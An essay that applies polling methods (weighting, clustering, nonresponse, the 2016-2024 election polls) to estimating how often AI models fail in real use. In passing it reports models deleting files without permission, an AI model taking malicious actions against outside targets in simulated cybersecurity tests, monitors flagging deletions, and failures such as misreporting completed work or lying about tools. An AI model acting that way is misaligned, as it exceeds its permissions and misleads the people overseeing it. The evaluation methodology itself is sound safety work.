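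Anthropic has used the same kind of selection for coding agents. According to *Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of the company's documents, its researchers took real internal sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, such as by deleting files without permission, and cut each one off just before the destructive act. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic decided not to make generally available, then continued from there. The researchers could see how each model behaves in a situation known to be dangerous, but they would need a sample of ordinary sessions to learn how often users would encounter one.

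### Traffic missing from the log

The random sample has gaps of its own. Williams and colleagues left out several kinds of traffic, each of which could plausibly differ from the rest:

| Left out | How the prompts may differ |
|---|---|
| Temporary chats | Subjects that users don't want in their history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | More routine office work |
| API | Instructions from other companies' software, many of them automated |
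| Codex | Tasks in which the model changes files and runs programs |
| Employees' traffic | More testing and experiments |
| Conversations with attachments | Contracts, scans, photographs, spreadsheets |

The effect on the estimate depends on how much traffic is missing and how different it is:

overall rate = c × (rate in the log) + (1 − c) × (rate in the missing traffic)

where c is the share of traffic that the log covers. If the log covers 60% and its failure rate is 16 per 100,000, while the missing 40% fails three times as often, the overall rate is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 48 = 28.8. The log would then understate the problem by almost half, however many conversations the developer drew from it.

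OpenAI's check after release could not reveal an error of this kind, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the real conversations of March 2026. Even the exact match on violent wrongdoing applies only to the ChatGPT conversations that remained after those exclusions.

A developer could treat each product as a separate sampling frame and combine the results in proportion to traffic, as pollsters did when they added mobile phones to their landline samples. OpenAI has taken a step toward this for coding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses at the second-highest severity level, which includes deleting cloud data without asking. On the same tasks, it flagged 73 responses by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

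But the sampling frame covers only tasks whose files the team could reconstruct and in which a model had used at least one tool, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Users who opt out

The developer decides whether to leave out Codex, but users decide whether to share their data. Opting out therefore resembles refusing an interview.

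The developer can correct for some differences between users who share their prompts and users who refuse. If users in one country opt out more often, the developer can give more weight to the remaining users from that country. The nonresponse is nonignorable if a difference remains after such corrections, meaning that users who opt out see more or fewer failures than users who share, even when they have the same country, subscription and usual topics.

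People who ask about an illness, an affair or a crime have more reason to keep their conversations private, and their prompts probably lead to more failures in categories such as self-harm and violent wrongdoing. Other people may opt out because their employer requires it. Their work prompts, such as requests for a spreadsheet formula, rarely lead to disallowed content but give the model many chances to misreport its work. The log could therefore understate how often some kinds of failure occur and overstate others.

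Suppose 70% of prompts come from users who share their data, and the model fails on 16 per 100,000 of these and 24 per 100,000 of the rest. The true failure rate is 18.4 per 100,000, so a log of only the shared prompts understates it by 13%. Meng's formula gives a correlation between sharing and failing of about −0.003, roughly a thirty-fifth of the correlation in the *Digest* poll. When failures are rare, even a correlation this small noticeably changes the estimated rate.

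Chance errors are also large when failures are rare. With 200,000 turns, the standard error in this example is about 3 per 100,000, slightly more than the bias of 2.4. The bias becomes the larger of the two at around 300,000 turns, after which the developer gains little by drawing more from the log. Developers should therefore worry first about sample size when the sample is small, and more about who is missing once they have millions of turns.

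Pollsters study people who refused to take part by going back to them, as Gallup's institute did in 1937. A developer could ask a random sample of users who opted out for permission to analyse a single conversation, although those who agreed would again be volunteers. If its privacy terms allow, it could also compare what users shared before opting out with the conversations of users who never opted out. Both checks are feasible for common failures but need very large samples for rare ones. To reliably distinguish a rate of 24 per 100,000 from one of 16 per 100,000, the developer would need about half a million conversations from each group.

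### Turns, conversations or users

The sampling unit in an election poll is the voter, because election law gives each voter one vote. Evaluators have to choose between sampling users, conversations or turns, and the choice can change the failure rate by a factor of several.

An imaginary service has 1,000 users. In one week, 900 light users each hold one conversation of two turns, counting only the user's messages, and 100 heavy users each hold four conversations of 20 turns. The light users account for 1,800 turns and the heavy users for 8,000. The model fails on 1 in 1,000 of the light users' turns and 1 in 100 of the heavy users' turns, perhaps because long conversations go wrong more easily.

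| What the evaluator draws | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random turn | (1,800 × 0.1% + 8,000 × 1%) / 9,800 | 0.83% |
| A random conversation, then a random turn in it | (900 × 0.1% + 400 × 1%) / 1,300 | 0.38% |
| A random user, then one of that user's turns at random | (900 × 0.1% + 100 × 1%) / 1,000 | 0.19% |

The model, the conversations and the grader are the same in every row. A developer could also ask what share of users see at least one failure in the week. If failures occur independently, 5.7% of users do, and almost all of them are heavy users.

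Someone who wants to know how many harmful replies a model will produce should sample turns, while someone who wants to know how many people it will affect should sample users. Online platforms face a similar choice when they measure how much of their content breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that weights content by exposure, so a post that many people saw counts for more than one that few people saw.

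OpenAI has used more than one sampling unit. Williams and colleagues sampled turns, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly and regenerated only the last reply in each. It still reported the results per 100,000 conversation turns. Under this design, a conversation with two turns is as likely to be selected as one with 40, and the first 39 turns of the longer conversation cannot be selected.

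Drawing one random turn from each conversation underrepresents turns from long conversations. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each result by the conversation's length, just as telephone pollsters give more weight to a respondent who shares a home with three other adults. If the sample contains only final turns, weighting can't make it represent earlier ones. Final turns may be unusual, since some users stop because they have what they wanted and others give up after a refusal. This matters less for comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, because both models answered the same kind of turn, but it does affect each model's rates.

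### Clusters and strata

An evaluator who has retrieved a conversation could easily test several turns from it. Those turns resemble each other, as neighbours on a city block do, so the design effect is the same as in area sampling:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of turns per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between failures within a conversation. With five turns from each of 40,000 conversations and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200,000 turns then give the same precision as about 91,000 independent ones, and the margin of error widens from ±5.5 to ±8.2 per 100,000.

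Test suites often have stronger clustering, because evaluators run each prompt several times or write many variations on one idea. If they run 100 prompts ten times each and the correlation is 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, and the 1,000 replies are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic runs 2,300 test sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, two for each. With a correlation of 0.5, those sessions would be equivalent to about 1,530 independent ones.

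Area samplers accepted this loss because travel between blocks was expensive. For ordinary chats there is no travel to save, so the evaluator should take one turn per conversation. Coding tasks are different, because the evaluator has to rebuild a workspace for each. The standard formula for the best number of replies per task is

m = √( (cost of a new task / cost of another reply) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

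If rebuilding a workspace costs nine times as much as generating one more reply and the correlation is 0.5, the evaluator should take three replies from each task.

Stratification can make an estimate more precise, but the usual proportional method barely helps when failures are rare. Suppose half the log consists of topics with a failure rate of 1 per 100,000, and the other half of topics with a rate of 31 per 100,000. Drawing exactly half the sample from each reduces the variance of the estimate by about one part in 7,000. Stratifying by city and country helped the pollster because most people within each stratum voted the same way. Here, nearly all replies in both halves are harmless, and the uncertainty comes from how many of the few failures end up in the sample.

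The evaluator gains more by drawing extra prompts from the riskier half and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. The standard deviation of a rare failure is roughly the square root of its rate, so under Neyman's rule about 85% of the sample should come from the riskier half. The variance then falls by a third, as if the sample were one and a half times as large. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies several such designs to models that work with code, including one that forms the strata from a risk score.

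Strata also help when the developer wants a separate estimate for a small group. A proportional sample of 200,000 turns would include only about 1,000 from a language with 0.5% of the traffic. At a failure rate of 16 per 100,000, those turns would most likely contain no failures, and the developer would learn very little about that language.

### Evaluators without a log

Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's private conversations, and a company releasing its first model has none. Both can write their own scenarios or, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, take prompts from public collections of chats.

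Even developers with large logs rely heavily on written scenarios. To test Claude Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behaviour, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them. To make such tests more realistic, Anthropic researchers added concrete background to scenario instructions by hand, so that the model conducting the test had less freedom to invent implausible details. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how easily its coding tests can be told apart from real use, and used it to see whether real deployment resources made them harder to distinguish. Even perfect realism would not make written scenarios a random sample of real use, because they have no known chance of selection.

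The UK government's AI Security Institute also used simulated scenarios to test GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because the wording affected the rate so much, the institute would have to know how often real instructions resemble each version to estimate a rate for real use. The tests do show that the failure can occur, at least in simulation.

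A company without a log could create one by releasing its model in stages. It could admit a random 1% of the people on a waiting list and draw prompts from their conversations before it admits the rest. Random admission matters because people who volunteer for early access are likely to be unusually enthusiastic and may spend their time testing the model's limits. Employees are available sooner but are even less typical.

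Outside evaluators could use a probability sample without reading anyone's conversations if the developer ran the evaluators' graders on randomly drawn turns and reported only the counts. The evaluators would have to trust the developer to draw fairly. They could make manipulation harder by having the developer commit to a numbered list of eligible turns, then supplying the random numbers that decide which turns to test.

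## What did weighting repair after 2016, and why did it fall short in 2020?

In 2016, many American pollsters did not weight their samples by education, and their polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in several of the states that decided the presidency. By 2020 nearly all of them did, yet the national polls had their largest error in 40 years. Weighting gives each group of voters its correct share of the sample, but it cannot ensure that the people who answer are typical of their group.

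### Giving each group its proper size

In post-stratification, the simplest kind of weighting, the pollster sorts respondents into groups after the interviews and weights each group to match its known share of the population.

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes 500 college graduates, although graduates make up only 35% of the electorate. Of the graduates, 60% support the Democrat, compared with 42% of everyone else. Without weighting, the Democrat's support is

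0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 42% = 51%

A respondent's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each graduate therefore counts as 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 of a person, and each non-graduate as 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. The estimate becomes

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 42% = 48.3%

In a two-candidate race, the Democrat goes from 2 points ahead to 3.4 points behind.

The correction of 2.7 points is the excess of graduates in the sample (15 points) multiplied by the gap in support between graduates and non-graduates (18 points). If either were zero, weighting by education would change nothing. A pollster can interview too many graduates for years without harm, as long as graduates vote much like non-graduates.

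Weighting costs some precision. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each respondent's weight. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 500 × 0.49 + 500 × 1.69 = 1,090, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,090, or about 917. Losing the equivalent of 83 interviews is a small price for removing an error of 2.7 points.

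Precision falls quickly as the weights become more unequal. Under Kish's formula, the design effect is 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / their average)². If Marist's design effect of 1.82 came entirely from weighting, the standard deviation of its weights was about 0.9 times their average. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, so it overstates the loss of precision when pollsters weight by something that predicts the vote very well.

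### Raking

Pollsters usually want their sample to match the population on several characteristics at once. Five variables with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, about one for every respondent in a typical poll, so many combinations would have no respondents. Pollsters also often know the population share of each age group and each education level, but not of every combination.

Raking needs only the population totals for each variable separately. The pollster adjusts the weights to match the first variable's totals, then the second's, and so on. Each adjustment partly undoes the previous ones, so the pollster repeats the cycle until the weights barely change.

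Suppose the same sample has 300 graduates under 50, 200 older graduates, 150 non-graduates under 50 and 350 older non-graduates. The targets are 35% graduates and 50% people under 50.

| Step | Graduates | Under 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Match education | 35.0% | 40.5% |
| Match age | 37.7% | 50.0% |
| Match education again | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| Match age again | 35.2% | 50.0% |

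After two rounds, the totals for age and education are both almost right. But raking does not guarantee the right number of young graduates, because no target was set for that combination. If a combination matters to the vote, such as white people without a degree, the pollster has to add it as a separate variable.

### An election poll on a games console

A more elaborate method, multilevel regression and post-stratification, can handle far more cells. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues tested it in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, using a sample about as unrepresentative as the *Literary Digest*'s. For the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign, they asked Xbox users whether they would vote for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample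 but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a Romney landslide.

Weighting by sex alone would have meant counting each woman about 7.6 times and each man about half a time. By Kish's formula, that would have cut the effective sample size to about 81,000. The team wanted to divide voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This gives 176,256 cells with about two respondents each, so the average answer within a cell would have been nearly useless.

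They estimated each cell's support with two regression models instead. The first predicted whether a person would choose one of the two main candidates, and the second predicted whether a person who did so would choose Obama. In the second model, the log-odds of choosing Obama are the sum of a baseline, an effect of the state's previous vote, and one term for each of the person's eight characteristics. So a 70-year-old woman in Wyoming gets an estimate even if nobody like her played Xbox, because the model can estimate the effects of age, sex and living in Wyoming from other respondents.

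The model is "multilevel" because it treats groups of terms, such as those for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., as draws from a common distribution. This pulls the estimates for states with little data toward what the rest of the model predicts. If states typically differ from that prediction by 5 percentage points, the weight on a state's own n respondents is roughly n / (n + 100), where 100 is the variance of one yes-or-no answer (0.25) divided by the variance between states (0.05²). A state's own data then get a weight of 20% with 25 respondents and 96% with 2,500.

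The last step is ordinary post-stratification:

estimate = Σ(N × ŷ) / ΣN

where N is the number of voters in a cell and ŷ the model's estimate of their support. The cell sizes came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. The US census bureau's population survey would have been a more obvious source, but it does not ask about party.

On the day before the election, the national estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 points from the result. The state estimates were less accurate, missing his share by 2.5 points on average, which is about 5 points on the margin between two candidates.

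The Xbox users had evidently voted much like other people of the same age, sex, party and voting history. Weighting the *Digest*'s returns by the 1932 vote still left Roosevelt 13 points too low because its readers had voted differently from otherwise similar people. Wang and colleagues also recorded each person's party and past vote before their first poll, so that people could not later change those answers to fit a new preference.

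By 2014, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues had already adjusted estimates from the same Xbox data for party affiliation and found that little of the movement in the polls came from actual changes of opinion. Much of the rest came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded.

### The missing variable of 2016

Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) reviewed the 2016 polls for AAPOR in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, using two measures of error on the margin between the main candidates. The absolute error ignores direction, while the signed error is positive if a poll was too favourable to the Democrat. If one poll is 10 points too Democratic and another is 10 points too Republican, their average absolute error is 10 points and their average signed error is zero.

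AAPOR's later review of 2024, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, recalculated both measures for earlier presidential elections under one set of rules. The results differ slightly from those in the earlier reviews:

| Year | Absolute, national | Absolute, state | Signed, national | Signed, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | 4.7 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | 3.3 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
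| 2008 | 2.2 | 3.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 5.7 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 4.8 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 3.0 | +2.5 | +2.6 |

The national polls of 2016 were good. They had Hillary Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2. But the states choose the president through the Electoral College, and the state polls were much worse. They showed her narrowly ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Trump won all three by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

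Some of this error came from voters who decided late. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week. In Wisconsin they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points, which moved the margin by almost 4 points (0.13 × 30) compared with an even split. In Florida and Pennsylvania the effect was about 2 points. Weighting could not have corrected for choices people made after their interviews.

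Weighting by education could have corrected for the overrepresentation of college graduates in 2016 polls. Graduates had long been more willing to take surveys, and that year they were also much more likely than other voters to support Hillary Clinton. State polls were only about half as likely as national polls to have adjusted for education, according to Pew Research Center. Andrew Smith, who directs the University of New Hampshire's poll, told PolitiFact that education "had never been an issue" before. When he weighted his poll by education after the election, it became accurate.

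New Hampshire was a favourable case for education weighting. In one Michigan poll, it reduced the error from 14 points to 7, still a very large miss. Automated telephone surveys supplied much of the polling in Michigan and Wisconsin, but the firms that ran them did not share their data, so the committee could not look closely at many other polls from the region. Kennedy and colleagues suspected that changes in turnout had also contributed to the error, but found only small and inconsistent effects of likely-voter models. They considered ballot order too, and Trump's name did come first in several close states, but being listed first is worth only about a third of a point.

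In 2017, pollsters could reasonably expect that weighting by education would fix most of what went wrong in 2016. Polls had underestimated Democrats in 2000 and 2012, and Kennedy and colleagues compared the direction of the error to a coin toss. In the 2018 midterms, the average signed error was only 0.1 points.

### 2020: the right groups and the wrong answer

In 2020 the polls overstated Joe Biden's margin over Trump by about 4 points, both nationally and in the states. The average absolute error in the state polls was smaller than in 2016, but much more of it was in the same direction, so averaging many polls did little to reduce it.

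Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, reviewed the failure for AAPOR, with the political scientist Joshua Clinton as chair. Polls by telephone and online were all too favourable to Democrats on average, whether the pollster had drawn the sample from voter lists, random telephone numbers or online panels. In races for senator and governor the error was larger still, at 6 points. The task force could rule out most of the familiar explanations as main causes:

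| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Late deciders | Only 4% of respondents in the final state polls named neither Biden nor Trump |
| No education weighting | Of 317 late state polls with known weights, 92% included education |
| Wrong mix of ages, races or education levels | Matching polls to the real result hardly changed these shares |
| Biden supporters who failed to vote | Voter records showed similar turnout among both candidates' supporters |
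| Too many early voters in the samples | The share of Election Day voters was about right |
| Hidden support for Trump | The error was larger in races where Trump was not a candidate |

For the third row, the task force took individual responses from several telephone polls and adjusted the weights until each poll reproduced the actual 2020 vote. It then checked which groups' shares had changed. The mix of age, sex, race and education barely changed, and the main change was in party. In polls that used random telephone numbers, the share of Republicans had to rise by about 4 points and the share of Democrats had to fall by about as much. In polls drawn from voter lists, both changes were about 2 points.

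This might suggest that pollsters should simply have weighted by party or by the 2016 vote. But the polls drawn from voter lists already contained roughly the right number of 2016 Trump voters, as their margins among people who recalled voting in 2016 show:

| State | Actual 2016 margin | 2016 margin in the weighted poll | 2016 margin needed to match the 2020 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Trump +1 | Trump +3 | Trump +12 |
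| Florida | Trump +1 | Trump +4 | Trump +10 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump +1 | Trump +4 | Trump +8 |
| Georgia | Trump +6 | Trump +3 | Trump +3 |

In Wisconsin, weighting the sample to match the official 2016 result would have reduced the number of Trump voters and made the estimate slightly worse. Political weights didn't clearly help other pollsters either. Of the late state polls, 22 were weighted by past vote, 46 by party and 249 by neither, and Clinton and colleagues saw no obvious difference in accuracy. This comparison shows that the weights were not enough, but it doesn't prove that they were useless, because pollsters who chose them may have had worse samples to begin with.

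### When respondents differ from the rest of their group

In a hypothetical cell of 100,000 voters, all women over 50 without a degree, half support candidate A and half support candidate B. If 0.9% of A's supporters and 1.0% of B's answer the pollster, the poll gets 450 responses from A's supporters and 500 from B's. It puts A at 450 / 950 = 47.4% and shows B ahead by 5.3 points in a tied race.

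Suppose the cell is too small in the sample, so the pollster doubles its weight. The 450 becomes 900 and the 500 becomes 1,000, so A still has 47.4%. Any other weight for the cell gives the same result, because it multiplies both numbers equally. If response differs in the same way in every cell, the whole poll is wrong by 5.3 points even though its demographics are exactly right.

This nonresponse is nonignorable if the pollster weights only by the size of each cell, though other weighting variables might make it ignorable. Suppose the cell contains equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, A is the Republican candidate, and 95% of each group support their own party's candidate.

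If Republicans answer at 0.9% and Democrats at 1.0%, whichever candidate they support, weighting by party removes all the bias. If the response rate depends on the candidate instead, the respondents in each party include slightly too many supporters of B. Weighting by party then raises A's share from 47.4% to 49.5% and reduces the error on the margin from 5.3 points to 1.

Party weighting removes most of the error from a small difference in response rates. In this example, a 4-point error would remain after weighting only if A's supporters answered at about two-thirds the rate of B's supporters within the same party. Either the difference in 2020 was that large, or something else was also wrong, such as the targets for party or the sample of new voters.

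New voters are a plausible source of the 2020 polling error. About 22 million more people voted in 2020 than in 2016, so at least 14% of the votes came from people who had not voted four years earlier. In the Michigan poll that the task force examined, 14% of respondents said they had not voted in 2016, while two commercial voter files put the true share at 27% and 34%. The new voters in that poll who named a candidate preferred Biden by 56 points, but a crude estimate from the change in the official totals gives a lead of only 18 points. If new voters made up 30% of the electorate and polls overstated Biden's lead among them by 20 points, this alone would cause a 6-point error in his overall lead. Weighting by past vote could not correct an error in new voters' preferences because they had no past vote.

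The task force could not choose between these explanations because it had data only from people who had responded. Suppose Republicans and Democrats responded at normal rates, but independents who supported Trump refused. Weighting the poll to match the election result would still increase the Republican share, since Republicans are the respondents most likely to support Trump. This would wrongly suggest that too few Republicans had responded, when the missing voters were independents.

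Clinton and colleagues thought it plausible that Trump's attacks on "fake" polls had led his strongest supporters to refuse to take part, but they could not test this. In an interview with Keeter, a fellow member of the task force (*Q&A*, 2021), Joshua Clinton described two ways to learn more. Researchers could try to persuade people who had refused polls to answer a new survey, or they could find out who had actually voted and check whether polls with the right mix of voters were more accurate.

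In September 2020, KFF, a health policy research organisation, surveyed 3,479 registered voters in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina, out of 31,500 it tried to reach (KFF, 2021). It made extra efforts to recruit Republicans, Hispanic voters and white voters without a degree, and weighted the results by party and by turnout in 2016 and 2018. After the election, it matched the whole sample, including people who had not answered, to official records of who voted. Once weighted, the respondents who voted closely resembled all the voters in the sample by race, education and party. Even so, the survey had overstated Biden's position by 3 points in North Carolina and 5 in Arizona.

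The errors remained when KFF counted only people who had voted, so mistaken turnout predictions could not explain them. Some people may have changed their minds in the six weeks between KFF's survey and the election, but most had already chosen a candidate. Within groups of the same race, education and party, Trump's supporters were probably less willing to respond.

### Weighting by party and past vote

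Despite the disappointing results of 2020, pollsters increasingly used political weights. Almost 70% of national polls in 2024 were weighted on party affiliation or past vote, according to *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026). The calculations are the same as for weighting on education, but the targets are harder to obtain.

For past vote, the target is an official election result. The difficulty is that respondents misremember, or prefer to say that they backed the winner. Suppose the last election was almost a tie, which the Republican narrowly won, and a pollster has a perfect sample of 500 people who voted for each candidate. Twenty of the Democratic voters now say they voted Republican, so the sample appears to contain 520 Republican voters and 480 Democratic ones. The pollster reduces the weight of the first group to 0.96 and raises the second to 1.04.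 If everyone votes the same way as before, the poll now gives the Democrat

480 × 1.04 + 20 × 0.96 ≈ 519 out of 1,000

or 51.9%. The correction has turned a perfect sample into one with an error of almost 4 points on the margin, in favour of the party that lost last time.

The last election's official result may also be the wrong target for weighting, because some people who voted then have died or moved, and others will stay home. If one side's voters return at a higher rate than the other's, that side will make up a larger share of returning voters than it did of voters in the last election.

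No official count of party affiliation exists, and people change their affiliation between elections, so Pew runs a separate reference survey each year, the National Public Opinion Reference Survey. People can answer online, on paper or by phone, and the response rate is high by current standards. Pew then weights its regular panel of about 10,000 adults to match the shares of Republicans and Democrats in the reference survey. This gives the panel the political balance of the better survey, along with any political bias that survey still has.

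Pew had weighted its panel by party since 2014 and still underestimated Trump's support in 2024. In June 2025 it added 2024 presidential vote to its weighting, as Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains. A panel avoids much of the error in recalled votes because Pew can ask most members right after the election how they voted and keep the answer. Pew also checks official records to see which members voted.

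The change had little effect. Of 184 estimates in two surveys from April and June 2025, 182 moved by a percentage point or less. For example, support for suspending asylum applications rose from 38% to 39%. Political results tended to move slightly toward Republican positions. Pew warns that other pollsters may see larger shifts, because Pew already weighted its panel by party, which has much of the same effect.

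Pew gives two reasons why past-vote weighting may work better now than it did in older studies. People may find it easier to admit to a computer than to an interviewer that they backed the loser or did not vote. Nonresponse has also become more predictable. Before 2016, surveys did not consistently underrepresent supporters of one party's presidential candidate, but they underrepresented Republicans in 2016, 2020 and 2024. If that pattern ends, Pew may drop the adjustment.

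### A better year, with the same bias

Pasek and colleagues calculated that the polls' average absolute error across all offices was 3.3 points in 2024, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. The 2024 state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. But the polls underestimated support for Republicans for the third presidential election in a row, which had rarely happened to either party since the 1930s.

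To see how much weighting had helped, the task force took the raw data from dozens of 2024 polls and applied the same weights to all of them:

| Weights applied | Average signed error |
|---|---|
| None | +8.6 |
| Demographics | +5.5 |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | +3.4 |

The last figure comes from fewer polls because 11 samples had no record of respondents' 2020 vote. Even so, the people who answered were clearly far too Democratic. Demographic weights removed about a third of the error, and weighting by past vote removed about another quarter. The remaining 3.4 points must come from differences within the groups, from new voters, or from weighting targets that did not fit the 2024 electorate.

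The task force found signs of all three. Polls reached too few Republicans relative to Democrats in Republican-leaning counties, and overstated Hispanic support for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. They also included too few people who had not voted in 2020, a group that leaned Republican. Most polls assumed that turnout would follow the same geographic pattern as in 2020, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden.

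Past-vote weighting also makes polls agree more closely. If 95% of each party's former voters vote for it again, the variance within each group is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an evenly divided electorate. The margin of error for 1,000 past voters then falls from ±3.1 to about ±1.4 points, provided that they recall their votes correctly and the weighting targets are correct. In the swing states of 2024, the standard deviation of the polls' margins around their state's average was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and lower than simple random samples of 1,000 people would produce. Pasek and colleagues found no evidence that pollsters had copied each other, and attributed the agreement mainly to similar methods. If the polls share a wrong assumption about past voters, they will all be wrong together, and their agreement will make them look more reliable than they are.

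No method guaranteed accuracy in 2024. Polls that weighted by party identification did slightly better on average, as did polls with detailed turnout models, but other practices of the firms that used these methods may explain the difference. Some firms that did not use past vote were as accurate as those that did. Republican pollsters were slightly more accurate than others, but perhaps only because they tend to publish results favourable to Republicans, which helps in a year when most polls overstate Democratic support. They had no such advantage in 2022.

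A pollster could have achieved a similar success in 2020 by arbitrarily adding 4 points to Trump's margin. Clinton and colleagues noted that arbitrary adjustments can look accurate in one election and fail in the next. Weighting by past vote is better justified, but it also depends on the previous election's voters still being a good guide.

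## Can weighting make an unrepresentative set of prompts representative?

An evaluator outside the company can't draw prompts from a developer's logs. The nearest substitute is a collection of chats that people have agreed to make public, which will be unrepresentative of all users, much as Xbox players were unrepresentative of all voters. Weighting corrected the Xbox poll but not the *Literary Digest*'s, so it might or might not correct a public set of prompts.

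### Volunteers' chats from 2023

The most direct test so far used WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website to anyone who let them publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and used deployment simulation to have five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final reply. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure. The researchers compared the results with failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

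*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the WildChat estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic. Across all five models, the correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65, and about one estimate in 20 missed by more than a factor of 11. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, an evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the real rate is between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

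That correlation is better than one might expect from volunteers' chats that were two to three years old. But the failure categories differ in frequency by a factor of up to 10,000, so any method that can tell common failures from rare ones will produce a decent correlation. Predicting which of two models would fail more often in a given category was harder. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

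The estimates were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what work the model has completed. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other 13 categories. This can't be the same kind of average as the threefold error, because an ordinary average over all 19 categories would be at least 12 even if the other 13 estimates had been perfect. A few very large errors probably account for much of the 37. Still, WildChat's poor results here make sense because its conversations contain little agent work. About 67% of those in the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% had only a greeting from the user. Calculator hacking was an exception among the six, at least for GPT-5.1, where WildChat produced a rate similar to the real one.

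Sheahan and Carroll counted every conversation once, without reweighting, so their result corresponds to the Xbox poll's raw answers. WildChat's users were also unusual in ways that weights might partly correct. The site required no account and lacked the usual limits on use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that it may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited content. Heavy users also dominate WildChat, compared with a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

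### Weighting chats and agent tasks

Suppose a public set contains 100,000 prompts, of which 95% are ordinary chat and 5% are agent tasks, in which the model uses tools to carry out a job. In real use, 60% of prompts are chat and 40% are agent tasks. The model fails on 10 in 100,000 chats and 200 in 100,000 agent tasks.

unweighted: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 per 100,000

weighted: 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 200 = 86 per 100,000

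Each chat counts as 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 of a prompt, and each agent task as 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 prompts. Without the weights, the estimate is less than a quarter of the true rate.

Weighting by a variable matters only if the variable predicts the outcome, as education predicted vote choice in 2016. If the share of writing requests in the set were 10 percentage points too high, and these failed at 12 per 100,000 while everything else failed at 10, weighting by topic would lower the estimated failure rate by only 0.2 per 100,000.

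By Kish's formula, the weights reduce the effective sample size from 100,000 to about 28,000. The actual loss of precision is larger because the prompts with the largest weights also fail most often. The 5,000 agent tasks would produce about ten failures, each counted eight times. The 95% margin of error is ±50 failures per 100,000 prompts, about the same as for a simple random sample of 13,000 real prompts. Adding 5,000 agent tasks would narrow it to ±35, while adding 95,000 chats would leave it at ±50.

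An evaluator who skipped the weights would report 19.5 with a margin of only ±9 and be confident in a figure that is far too low.

### Published totals

Weighting requires a source for totals like the 60% and 40% in the example. Pollsters take these totals from the census and official election results, and evaluators can take them from the usage studies that AI companies publish.

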